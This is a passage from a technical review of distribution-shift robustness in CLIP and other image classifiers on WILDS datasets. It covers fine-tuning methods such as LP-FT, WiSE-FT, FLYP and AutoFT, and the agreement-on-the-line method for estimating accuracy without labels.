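The YFCC experiment is the most convincing because it kept the images but removed nearly all the language. The researchers took a network pretrained on the YFCC images alone, labeled 1.7 million of those images by searching their text for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on those labels as an ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, and averaged 18.8% under shift, compared with CLIP's 19.9%. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

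Shi and colleagues agree that the data explain the advantage. Where they differ is in whether to call the result robustness.

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, its advantage should depend on how well those images cover the new setting. The web has many sketches, paintings and photos of household objects from odd angles, which would explain CLIP's large gains on ImageNet's variants. It also has many photos of animals, but few grainy night-time frames with half an animal at the edge. Labeled satellite images are rarer, and patches of stained lymph node are rarer still. CLIP should therefore sit somewhat above the line on iWildCam, less so on FMoW and not at all on Camelyon17.

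The scores are broadly compatible with this order, but they are a weak test of it because the estimates for iWildCam and FMoW overlap and there is no estimate for Camelyon17. Miller and colleagues' argument also predicts a lift on FMoW, but for the different reason that zero-shot CLIP has no bias toward the training years. The classifier they trained on CLIP's features stayed close to the FMoW line, which favors the data explanation. However, that classifier had learned from the training years, so it isn't a test of zero-shot CLIP.

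*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) suggests that the selection of pretraining images matters as well as their variety. It compared CLIP models from several pretraining datasets on COVAR, a benchmark that includes images with varied backgrounds. Models pretrained on carefully filtered data relied less on the background, and larger models were not reliably more robust. Reliance on the background is a likely cause of errors at new camera traps, so filtered pretraining data might help on iWildCam, though the study did not test this.

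### Test images in the pretraining data

A model pretrained on web data may already have seen some of the test images. WILDS and the datasets it draws on are public, and few developers of large models publish their full training data. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (2026) treats this as a serious concern for satellite benchmarks. It rates the contamination risk of the benchmarks it uses and distinguishes strict zero-shot testing from cases where a model gets no further training but may have seen the data before. The ratings describe possible exposure and don't establish that any model saw a test image.

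Leaked test images would inflate effective robustness even if they came equally from both test sets. Suppose a hypothetical model lies exactly on the FMoW line, with 28.0% ID and 23.6% OOD accuracy. If it then memorized the answers to a tenth of each set, its scores would rise to 35.2% and 31.3%. The line predicts 30.0% OOD accuracy at the new ID score, so the leak would create 1.3 points of effective robustness. If only OOD images had leaked, the whole 7.6-point OOD gain would count as effective robustness.

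*DataComp* removed test images from its training pool, which is the best protection when developers control the data. For models trained on private data, researchers could test on satellite images taken after training ended. FMoW's classes are ordinary kinds of buildings and land use, so new images of them are not hard to find, though people would have to label them.

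## How much of the advantage survives fine-tuning?

On ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning removes much of a pretrained model's effective robustness, and several methods recover part of it. These methods have less to recover on WILDS, because zero-shot models do so poorly there that ordinary fine-tuning greatly raises their OOD scores. In comparisons that start from the same model, the methods add at most about six points of OOD performance on iWildCam and three or four on FMoW. Some of that gain comes from higher ID scores.

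### Effective robustness peaks, then fades

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned pretrained networks on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after every epoch. Most of the ImageNet runs started from networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images.

The effective robustness of pretrained networks peaked partway through fine-tuning and then shrank. ID and OOD accuracy were both still rising as it shrank, but OOD accuracy was rising more slowly than the baseline trend predicts. Networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above that trend.

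The effective robustness left at the end of fine-tuning depended on the test set. One large network had none on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

Every standard model got 4.8% of the ImageNet test images wrong in common. At its peak, the best network correctly classified 10% of those, or 237 images. The researchers looked through all 237 and found no pattern.

None of the methods tried for keeping the advantage worked. One was to keep training on some of the pretraining data during fine-tuning. A small network pretrained on ImageNet normally fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. With ImageNet data mixed in, it kept 63%, but its effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 was no higher, so staying accurate on the pretraining task is not enough to keep the advantage.

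Larger pretraining datasets raised the peak, but they don't guarantee a better result after fine-tuning. Hwang and Cheung (2024) found in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* that CLIP models pretrained on the largest datasets lost the most robustness when fine-tuned on small datasets, and ended up less robust than models pretrained on less data. The ordinary supervised models in the study didn't show this pattern.

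None of these experiments used WILDS datasets. Ramanujan and colleagues looked for the same decline on iWildCam, which is part of WILDS, and didn't find it, so it may not happen on every dataset.

### Separating robustness from higher ID accuracy

One can test whether a method moves a model above the line or only along it by comparing the result with an ordinarily fine-tuned version of the same model. The baseline trend gives the OOD change expected from the difference in ID score, and any OOD gain beyond that is movement above the line.

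The FMoW slope of 0.952 is for average accuracy, while the results reported for these methods are worst-region accuracy. The exact slope rarely matters, though, because most of the methods hardly change ID accuracy.

The slope matters more on iWildCam, where the published slope of 0.7 is for plain accuracy, not macro F1. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists macro F1 scores for two larger networks with ordinary training. One scored 52.8 ID and 38.5 OOD, and the other scored 55.8 and 41.4. Together with the original WILDS baseline (47.0 and 31.0), these scores suggest a slope of about 1.3. Three networks are too few for a reliable trend, so it is safer to calculate with both slopes and give a range.

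### Training the last layer first

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, blame the loss of robustness on the network's last layer. Developers usually start this layer from random weights. While it is still bad, its errors cause large changes in the rest of the network. Their remedy, LP-FT, has two steps:

1. Freeze the pretrained network and train only the last layer, which is called linear probing.
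2. Starting from that last layer, train the whole network.

An invented example shows why this can help. An input has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained network computes x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply by 2. But x₂ is always zero in the training data.

- **Linear probing** finds the multiplier 2, and the model is right everywhere.
- **Ordinary fine-tuning** from a multiplier of zero changes both parts at once. With very small training steps, it ends with an internal feature of 1.6x₁ + x₂ and a multiplier of 1.25. The output is 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is right on the training data and wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.
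- **LP-FT** starts the second step with the multiplier 2. There is no error left to correct, so nothing changes.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes how the network responds to the kinds of input it trains on, but leaves its response to other inputs as it was, and a single last layer can't suit both. For a linear network trained to predict a number, they prove that

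√(OOD error) ≥ √σ · [(c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε]

Here φ measures how far the starting last layer is from the best one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The correct weights are w, and k is the number of internal features. The value c measures how much the pretrained features overlap with directions missing from the training data, and σ is how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least. The bound matters when the pretrained features are good (small ε) and the last layer starts out bad (large φ). It holds throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem.

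Their experiments on ten distribution shifts fit the theory well. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy ID and 59.3% OOD, linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%, and LP-FT averaged 85.7% and 68.9%. On one dataset of animal photos, LP-FT changed the internal features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. They chose all the settings using ID data.

One of the ten shifts used FMoW images, but with training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe. On this shift, LP-FT raised OOD accuracy from 32.0% to 36.8% and lowered ID accuracy from 56.5% to 51.8%.

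The gains are smaller on the official WILDS versions. Goyal and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B/16, again choosing settings on ID data only. On iWildCam, LP-FT scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning ID (49.7 against 48.1) but no higher OOD (34.7 against 35.0). On FMoW, ID accuracy was almost the same (68.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 68.4% for LP-FT), and LP-FT raised worst-region accuracy from 39.2% to 40.4%. This would be a small move above the line, but the margins of error are about as large as the gain.

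The likely reason is that CLIP's features are not good enough for these tasks. The theory predicts that linear probing beats full fine-tuning in the new setting when the features are good. On WILDS, linear probing does worse, scoring 31.1 on iWildCam and 30.5% on FMoW. Kumar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped in a weaker pretrained network. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that when models trained on one style of image had to classify others, linear probing was the least robust of seven methods, at 61% against 73% for full fine-tuning. The distortion argument is plausible where it applies, but a developer can't assume it applies to a new task.

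### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a zero-shot model in the ordinary way, then average each of its weights with the original value:

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

θ₀ stands for the zero-shot weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones. With α = 0 the result is the zero-shot model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The averaged model costs no more to run than either.

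Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between their weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally gives a useless model. When only the last layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues studied this case and found that the models make different mistakes. On most of the shifted datasets, the zero-shot model was also more confident, so the average tended to follow its answer where that was needed.

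These are their scores for ViT-L/14, with the ID score first and the OOD score second:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and five variants | 76.6 → 73.4 | 86.2 → 68.6 | 86.8 → 76.9 |
| iWildCam | 15.1 → 15.5 | 52.1 → 39.9 | 55.8 → 46.1 |
| FMoW (worst region OOD) | 28.0 → 23.8 | 73.3 → 46.0 | 73.0 → 49.5 |

On FMoW, OOD accuracy rose by 3.5 points while ID accuracy fell slightly, so the whole gain is above the line. On iWildCam, both scores rose. The higher ID score would account for 2.5 to 4.7 points of the 6.2-point OOD gain, which leaves 1.5 to 3.7 above the line. Wortsman and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout this column, so they didn't need OOD data to choose it. They also report slightly higher scores for an "optimal" α, but they chose that value using the test results.

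*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* gives a baseline trend for ImageNetV2 with a slope of 0.9225 and an offset of −0.4896 on the logit scale. Relative to this trend, zero-shot ViT-L/14 has 5.8 points of effective robustness, the fine-tuned model has −0.1 and the averaged model has 1.8. Averaging therefore recovers about a third of the zero-shot model's advantage, at much higher accuracy.

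Other researchers have had less success with WiSE-FT on WILDS. Goyal and colleagues chose α by ID validation accuracy. For an ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-B/16, WiSE-FT then added 6.5 OOD points on the ImageNet variants but none on iWildCam or FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* found limited OOD gains, and the best α was 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, which keeps little of the zero-shot model. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), setting α to 0.5 made models worse on iWildCam but helped on DomainNet.

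That paper attributes the result to zero-shot CLIP being too weak on iWildCam to contribute anything. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because zero-shot ViT-L/14 scores only 15.5 there and still added 6.2 points. Model size or fine-tuning details may also matter. Running the same fine-tuning recipe on both sizes of CLIP, with α fixed at 0.5, would help distinguish these possibilities.

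WiSE-FT also needs a model that can classify without further training. For pretrained networks that can't, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averaged the weights of a linear-probed model and an LP-FT model.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

*Model soups* (2022) leaves out the zero-shot model and averages several fine-tuned ones. A developer fine-tunes the same pretrained network K times with different settings and then computes

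θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K

The average of the K models is often better than the best single one, which is the model a developer would normally keep. The average takes the same compute to run as a single model, but the developer has to train all K. The WILDS entries combined more than 70 models.

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of these entries beside those of an ordinarily trained network of the same type, ViT-L. On iWildCam, the soup raised the ID score from 55.8 to 57.6 and the OOD score from 41.4 to 43.3. The trend predicts an OOD score between 42.7 and 43.7, so the soup seems to have moved along the line. On FMoW, the soup raised the ID score from 66.9% to 69.5% and the OOD score from 46.1% to 47.6%, which is about a point below the OOD score the trend predicts.

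It is harder to say whether OOD data influenced these entries. The WILDS *get started* page lists separate ID and OOD validation sets for both datasets, so entrants could have used either.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning trains CLIP to pick a class from a fixed list instead of matching images with captions, and it usually changes only the image half of the model. Goyal and colleagues keep the original method, which they call FLYP, for "finetune like you pretrain":

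1. Turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra".
2. For a batch of images and their captions, compute the similarity sᵢⱼ between every image i and every caption j.
3. Adjust both the image half and the text half of CLIP to lower the loss, which for image i is −log(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)). A matching term does the same for each caption.
4. Classify new images as a zero-shot model would.

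If a batch contains two images of zebras, the loss pushes each image away from the other's caption, even though that caption is correct. Goyal and colleagues removed these cases in a test on tissue patches, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

The researchers also tried to find out which part of the method matters. On iWildCam, returning to the ordinary classification loss while still training the text encoder lowered the ID score by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6. Freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. No single change explained the whole benefit, and the researchers say they don't know why matching the pretraining loss works so well.

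With ViT-B/16, FLYP scored 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD on iWildCam, compared with 48.1 and 35.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. The trend predicts an OOD score of 37.7 to 40.1 for a model with an ID score of 52.2, so FLYP seems to have moved the model below the line. Averaging the FLYP weights with the zero-shot weights raised the OOD score to 37.1, still slightly less than predicted.

FLYP did better on FMoW, where ID accuracy was almost unchanged at 68.6% and worst-region accuracy rose from 39.2% to 41.3%. Nearly all of that increase is a gain in effective robustness. Goyal and colleagues used no OOD data to choose settings on either dataset.

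### Learning the objective from OOD examples

ID accuracy can be a poor guide for choosing fine-tuning settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with two different learning rates. The resulting models were within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but their accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points.

AutoFT uses a small set of labeled OOD examples to make that choice. It also chooses the loss itself, as a weighted sum of nine parts:

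loss = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₉L₉

The parts include the ordinary classification loss, CLIP's pretraining loss and penalties for moving away from the pretrained weights. Choi and colleagues search for good weights as follows:

1. Pick values for the nine weights, the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed.
2. Fine-tune the model on ID data for a few steps (ten on iWildCam and FMoW).
3. Score it on up to 1,000 labeled OOD examples.
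4. Repeat, using earlier results to guess which values are promising. On the two WILDS datasets they made 500 attempts.
5. Fine-tune fully on the ID data with the best values.

The OOD examples come from different cameras or years than the final test data and are not in the fine-tuning data. On most of the datasets, the search uses at most 5% more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

On iWildCam, AutoFT with ViT-B/16 scored 51.0 ID and 38.3 OOD. The trend predicts 36.9 to 38.6 OOD, so the model is between 0.3 points below the line and 1.4 points above it. The result is clearer on FMoW, where ID accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.1% but worst-region accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.3%, about 4.5 points more than predicted.

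Most of AutoFT's OOD gain on iWildCam comes from the OOD examples and not from the more flexible loss. When Choi and colleagues ran the same search with ID validation data, AutoFT scored 52.3 ID and 35.8 OOD, almost the same OOD score as FLYP. A loss learned on FMoW and reused on iWildCam scored 35.5 OOD. AutoFT reached 37.2 with just 200 OOD examples, and using more than 1,000 didn't help further.

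This makes the comparison with the other methods uneven. Choi and colleagues list the same baseline scores that Goyal and colleagues published, which came from models tuned on ID data only. A fairer test would use the same 1,000 examples to choose the learning rate and stopping point for ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a hospital or conservation group can often label a few hundred images from a second site, and the results suggest that doing so would be worthwhile.

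Choi and colleagues also measure "effective robustness" differently, as the vertical distance between curves they draw by averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, rather than the distance from a baseline trend.

### The gains are larger on ImageNet

The table compares each method's OOD gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Numbers in brackets estimate how much of the gain is above the line.

| Method and model | OOD data used for settings? | ImageNet variants | iWildCam | FMoW, worst region |
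|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FT, ViT-B/16 | No | +5.7 | −0.3 (−2.3 to −1.3) | +1.2 (+1.3) |
| FLYP, ViT-B/16 | No | +5.4 | +0.6 (−4.5 to −2.1) | +2.1 (+2.0) |
| AutoFT, ViT-B/16 | Yes | +6.7 | +3.3 (−0.3 to +1.4) | +3.1 (+4.5) |
| WiSE-FT, ViT-B/16, α chosen on ID data | No | +6.5 | 0.0 | No gain |
| WiSE-FT, ViT-L/14, α = 0.5 | No | +8.3 | +6.2 (+1.5 to +3.7) | +3.5 (+3.8) |
| Model soup, ViT-L | Unclear | – | +1.9 (−0.4 to +0.6) | +1.5 (−1.3) |

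Every method with an ImageNet score gained more on ImageNet than on either WILDS dataset. The main reason is probably that ordinary fine-tuning reduces accuracy on the ImageNet variants, and a better method can avoid that loss. For ViT-B/16, average accuracy on the variants falls from 58.7% to 54.8%. The same procedure raises the OOD score from 11.0 to 35.0 on iWildCam and from 18.7% to 39.2% on FMoW. A method designed to preserve the zero-shot model's abilities therefore has much less to preserve on WILDS.

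These estimates are rough because ordinary fine-tuning gives quite different results when different groups do it. On FMoW, the ordinarily fine-tuned ViT-L in the leaderboard comparison scored 66.9% ID and 46.1% OOD, while the one that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned scored 73.3% and 46.0%. Based on the first model, the second model's OOD accuracy is about seven points lower than expected for its ID accuracy. That difference is larger than any method's gain on FMoW, so comparisons between papers are much less reliable than comparisons within one.

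The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, can matter as much as these methods. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets, including FMoW and Camelyon17. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the optimizer AdamW gave 8.1 points higher OOD accuracy on average than SGD, but only 2.1 points higher ID accuracy. They traced the gap to the first layer, which SGD changes too much. Freezing that layer, which holds less than 1% of the weights, made SGD about as good as AdamW. They chose the learning rate on ID data and set new records on both WILDS datasets.

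On Camelyon17, these methods have little room to help because ordinary fine-tuning already brings a large CLIP model to 96.0% accuracy at the test hospital. Goyal and colleagues found that FLYP raised accuracy from 89.1% to 90.3% on PatchCamelyon, a related set of tissue patches, but that test involves no distribution shift.

### The best recent results

In early 2024, AutoFT held the records on iWildCam and FMoW. Choi and colleagues used a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, and averaged its fine-tuned weights with those of the zero-shot model. The averaged model scored 63.5 ID and 52.0 OOD on iWildCam, and 72.1% and 51.8% on FMoW. The FMoW result is almost exactly what the trend predicts from the ordinary ViT-L on the leaderboard, and the iWildCam result is between 0.3 and 5.1 points above the prediction, depending on the slope. So although AutoFT moved the smaller model above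 the FMoW line, much of the gain in the record scores may just be movement along the trend.

In 2026, Gardès and colleagues continued DINOv3's pretraining and reached 52.9 on iWildCam and 53.3 on FMoW. These scores appear slightly higher than those of the best fine-tuned models. Leads of one or two points between different papers don't mean much, but the scores do show that a small classifier on top of such a network can compete with those models.

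Other recent work compares methods on the same CLIP model, which makes the methods easier to judge. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* guides fine-tuning with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal features into simpler parts. With ViT-B/16, this method had the highest OOD score on iWildCam of those compared, including FLYP, WiSE-FT and two newer ones. On FMoW, it matched the best ID accuracy and had the highest worst-region accuracy, which suggests a gain above the line. However, a much simpler L2 penalty did equally well on FMoW.

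*Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* presents a method that keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adapts to each new setting using a few images from that setting. With ViT-B/16, the method beat an earlier one of the same kind by 5.1 points of macro F1 on iWildCam and 3.1 points of worst-region accuracy on FMoW. With ViT-L/14, the gains were 2.1 and 0.3 points. Because the method uses images from the new setting, its scores are not directly comparable with those of models that have never seen that setting.

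In 2023, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP model with stain color jitter and reached 97.1% on Camelyon17, which is still one of the highest published scores.

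## Can the line predict accuracy in a new setting without labels?

The line can often predict accuracy to within a few percentage points without labels, provided that models' accuracies in the original and new settings follow a line. The method replaces accuracy with the rate at which pairs of models agree, which can be measured without labels. Its main weakness is that you can't always tell from unlabeled images whether accuracy follows a line. On Camelyon17, where it doesn't, the method's estimate was off by about 13 points in one test.

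### Agreement follows the same line

Fitting a baseline trend takes labeled data from the new setting, so the trend is little use to a hospital that hasn't labeled any of its own slides. Baek and colleagues avoided the need for these labels by using the agreement between two classifiers, which is the share of images to which they give the same class, whether or not it is the right one. A developer can measure agreement on unlabeled images.

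Baek et al. (2022) plotted the agreement between each pair of neural networks on ID data against their agreement on OOD data. Wherever the networks' accuracies followed a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and offset, a pattern they call agreement on the line. The agreements generally didn't follow a line where the accuracies didn't.

Agreement on the line only requires the shift to move agreement and accuracy in the same way. The two don't have to be equal, and networks can easily agree on a wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of language models on a collection of tests. When both models in a typical pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if the models were accurate.

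Nobody has fully explained why that happens. It seems to depend on the kind of model, since Baek and colleagues did not find it for linear classifiers trained on raw pixels.

### The estimation procedure

The simpler of their two methods, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Take several networks trained on the same task and measure each one's ID accuracy on labeled test images.
2. For every pair, measure agreement on the ID test images and on unlabeled images from the new setting.
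3. Put the agreements on the probit scale and fit a line through the pairs, which gives a slope a and an offset b.
4. Check that the pairs lie close to the line, with an R² above about 0.95.
5. Estimate each network's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

Here is an invented example with three networks, A, B and C, whose ID accuracies are 60%, 70% and 80%:

| Pair | Agreement on ID images | Agreement on new images |
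|---|---|---|
| A and B | 62% | 53% |
| A and C | 66% | 57% |
| B and C | 74% | 65% |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.916 and an offset of −0.203. For network C, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.842, so the estimate is Φ(0.916 × 0.842 − 0.203), or 71.5%. The estimates for A and B are 51.1% and 60.9%.

The other method, ALine-D, makes more use of the individual pairs. For networks i and j, it assumes that

½[Φ⁻¹(OODᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(OODⱼ)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(IDᵢ) + Φ⁻¹(IDⱼ)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}

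The part in curly brackets is the pair's average accuracy on ID data, where labels are available, minus its agreement on the same data. ALine-D multiplies this difference by the slope and adds the result to the pair's agreement on the new images. Each pair gives one equation, with the two networks' OOD accuracies as unknowns. Two networks form only one pair, so the method needs at least three networks. In the example, ALine-D estimates OOD accuracies of 51.2%, 60.8% and 71.6%, almost the same as ALine-S.

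ALine-S assumes that every network lies exactly on the line, meaning that none has any effective robustness. If a network is actually five points above the line, ALine-S will underestimate its accuracy by five points. The method can therefore predict how well an ordinary network will do but can't identify unusually robust ones.

### Prediction errors on iWildCam and Camelyon17

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested both methods on a varied collection of networks. They compared them with four other estimators that need no OOD labels:

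- **Average confidence** is the average probability that a network gives to the class it picks.
- **Difference of confidence** starts from ID accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence.
- **Thresholded confidence** finds the cutoff at which the share of ID images above it equals ID accuracy, then counts the share of new images above the same cutoff.
- **Raw agreement** takes the agreement rate on the new images as the estimate.

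The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is for networks that the researchers first adapted to the new hospital's images with a method called TENT.

| Estimator | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | Camelyon17, adapted networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 23.9 | 21.7 | 6.9 |
| Difference of confidence | 2.7 | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| Thresholded confidence | 7.1 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
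| Raw agreement | 3.0 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| ALine-S | 3.5 | 12.9 | 2.3 |
| ALine-D | 2.8 | 13.5 | 2.3 |

On iWildCam, ALine-D did about as well as the best of the other estimators. On Camelyon17, none of the estimators was good enough to use on unadapted networks. These networks averaged 66% accuracy at the test hospital, so an estimate that was off by 13 points would put them at 53% or 79%.

The ranking of the estimators also depends on which networks are tested. In the original tests by Baek and colleagues, average confidence beat ALine-D on iWildCam, but here average confidence was by far the worst.

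### Adapting the networks first

Adaptation with TENT, which uses no labels, reduced the errors on Camelyon17 to about two points. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal features using averages and spreads stored during training. TENT recalculates these statistics from the new images, then adjusts the rescaling to make the network's predictions more confident.

After adaptation, accuracy at the test hospital rose from 66% to 86%. A clear line also appeared, with R² rising from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. Recalculating the averages may remove much of the difference in stain color between hospitals, as stain normalization does.

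Kim and colleagues explain the new line with the Gaussian model that Miller and colleagues proposed. The model predicts a perfect line if a shift only stretches or shrinks the features without changing their directions. Kim and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 photos with added noise, using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two directions are the same. The similarity between the class averages of the clean and noisy photos was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after. The model then predicted a slope of 0.753, and the fitted slope was 0.778. This is one of the few checks of the model's slope against real networks, though it did not use tissue slides.

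Adapted networks can perform poorly even when they follow a clear line. On ImageNet photos with one kind of noise, the line was tight, but the networks still lost about 40 points of accuracy.

Adaptation methods also have settings that a user must choose without OOD labels. On Camelyon17, choosing the settings with the best ID accuracy gave models that averaged 0.6 points below the best available, while two other label-free selection methods averaged 8.0 and 23.5 points below. Adaptation strengthened the trends less consistently in vision transformers, which normalize their features differently. This matters for hospitals because many newer pretrained networks are transformers.

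### Fine-tuned models can agree too much

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network are convenient to compare, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines what makes such copies differ enough for the method to work.

One experiment trained linear classifiers on CLIP's unchanged features and varied one source of randomness at a time: the classifier's starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which tenth of the training data it saw. The accuracies followed the same line in all three cases, but the agreements matched that line only when the starting weights varied. In the other two cases, the classifiers agreed nearly as often on images from the new setting as on images from the original one, so the agreement line was close to the diagonal and the accuracy estimates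 were too high.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, ALine-D's average relative error was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets. A relative error of 10% on a true accuracy of 50% is five percentage points.

Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for this, but the result Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved for linear classifiers suggests a reason. Training doesn't change a classifier's weights in directions absent from the training data, so two classifiers that start from different random weights will still differ in those directions, which affect predictions only on unfamiliar images. If both start from the same weights and see the same examples in a different order, they should end up nearly identical and agree on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

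Random starting weights also worked best when the researchers lightly fine-tuned all of CLIP, but they worked less well there, with an average error of 29.4% on the corrupted photos. For a network trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, any of the three sources was enough.

The detailed comparisons between sources of randomness cover CIFAR-10, Office-Home and text tasks. For the WILDS datasets, Saxena and colleagues report results for classifiers with random starting weights on CLIP's features. The table shows the average relative errors:

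| Estimator | FMoW | iWildCam | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 19.9% | 57.3% | 8.8% |
| Difference of confidence | 8.8% | 69.6% | 8.9% |
| Thresholded confidence | 12.2% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| Raw agreement | 141.3% | 46.4% | 13.3% |
| ALine-S | 7.3% | 25.3% | 6.4% |
| ALine-D | 14.3% | 22.1% | 10.1% |
| R² of the agreement line | above 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

ALine-S gave the best estimates on FMoW, as one would expect from the dataset's tight line, but it was only slightly better than difference of confidence. ALine-D did worse there than two competing methods. Estimates from raw agreement were, on average, more than twice the true accuracy, so the classifiers must often have agreed on the wrong type of building or land use.

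Mixing copies of different pretrained networks is riskier for images than for text. Language models pretrained on different text followed a single line after fine-tuning, but image models with different pretraining can follow different lines, as they do for macro F1 on iWildCam. The method also isn't reliable for zero-shot models. The correlation was weak when Saxena and colleagues tested checkpoints from a language model's pretraining without fine-tuning them.

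### Does a weak agreement trend give a reliable warning?

Without labels, a user can't plot the accuracy line but can plot the agreement line, so a low R² for agreement is the natural warning sign, and it often works. Saxena and colleagues list ten kinds of synthetic image damage for which R² was between 0.85 and 0.93. The average errors of the two ALine methods on these ranged from 30% to 74%. An R² of 0.9 is therefore a bad sign here, although it would be respectable in many fields.

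However, R² doesn't reliably predict the size of the error. Camelyon17 had the lowest R² in that study and some of the smallest errors. This is partly because the task has only two equally common classes, so accuracy rarely falls far below 50% and relative errors can't get very large. In tests by Kim and colleagues, iWildCam also had an R² of 0.4 or less, yet the ALine estimates were off by only about three points.

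There is also no dependable alternative to switch to after a warning. Saxena and colleagues found that thresholded confidence was generally much better when the agreement trend was weak, but on iWildCam its error was 37.3%, compared with 22.1% for ALine-D.

A disagreement line can give false reassurance, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* found a case on Camelyon17 where disagreement between models followed a clear line but their errors did not. These were random features models with 3,000 to 49,000 features, trained on 1,000 patches from one hospital and tested on patches from another.

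These were very simple models that predicted a number, so the result is little evidence of how often neural networks would behave this way, but the reason applies to any model. Suppose two hospitals have identical slides, but their pathologists disagree about which borderline cells count as tumor. Every network makes the same predictions at both hospitals, so the agreement rates are the same but accuracy differs. No method that uses only images and predictions can detect that difference.

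The same paper proves that, in its simplified setting, the lines for error and disagreement have the same slope but can have different offsets. If the offsets differ, anyone who used the disagreement line's offset would get estimates that were all too high or all too low, and the plot wouldn't show this bias. In the theory, models that differ only in their random weights follow a disagreement line, but models that differ only in their training data don't. This resembles what Saxena and colleagues found for CLIP.

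### What a hospital or a wildlife survey could conclude

A hospital could reasonably hold off on using a tumor detector if its estimated accuracy is low, but a high estimate is not enough to approve one, even if models fall close to the agreement line. The estimate also combines missed tumors with false alarms, which have very different consequences for patients.

Labeling a small sample is a strong alternative to all of these methods. At the accuracies that Kim and colleagues observed, 200 independently chosen labeled images would estimate accuracy with an average error of slightly less than three percentage points. This error is about the same as ALine-D's on iWildCam and far smaller than that of any of the estimators for the unadapted networks on Camelyon17. Labeling works under any shift, although a hospital would have to spread the sample over many slides, since a model's predictions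 on patches from the same slide tend to be right or wrong together.

Often the hospital only needs to know which of several models to use. If the line holds, the hospital can pick the model with the best ID accuracy. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) compared this rule with a ranking based on unlabeled images. They ranked six pretrained models by how well each would detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from a new institution.

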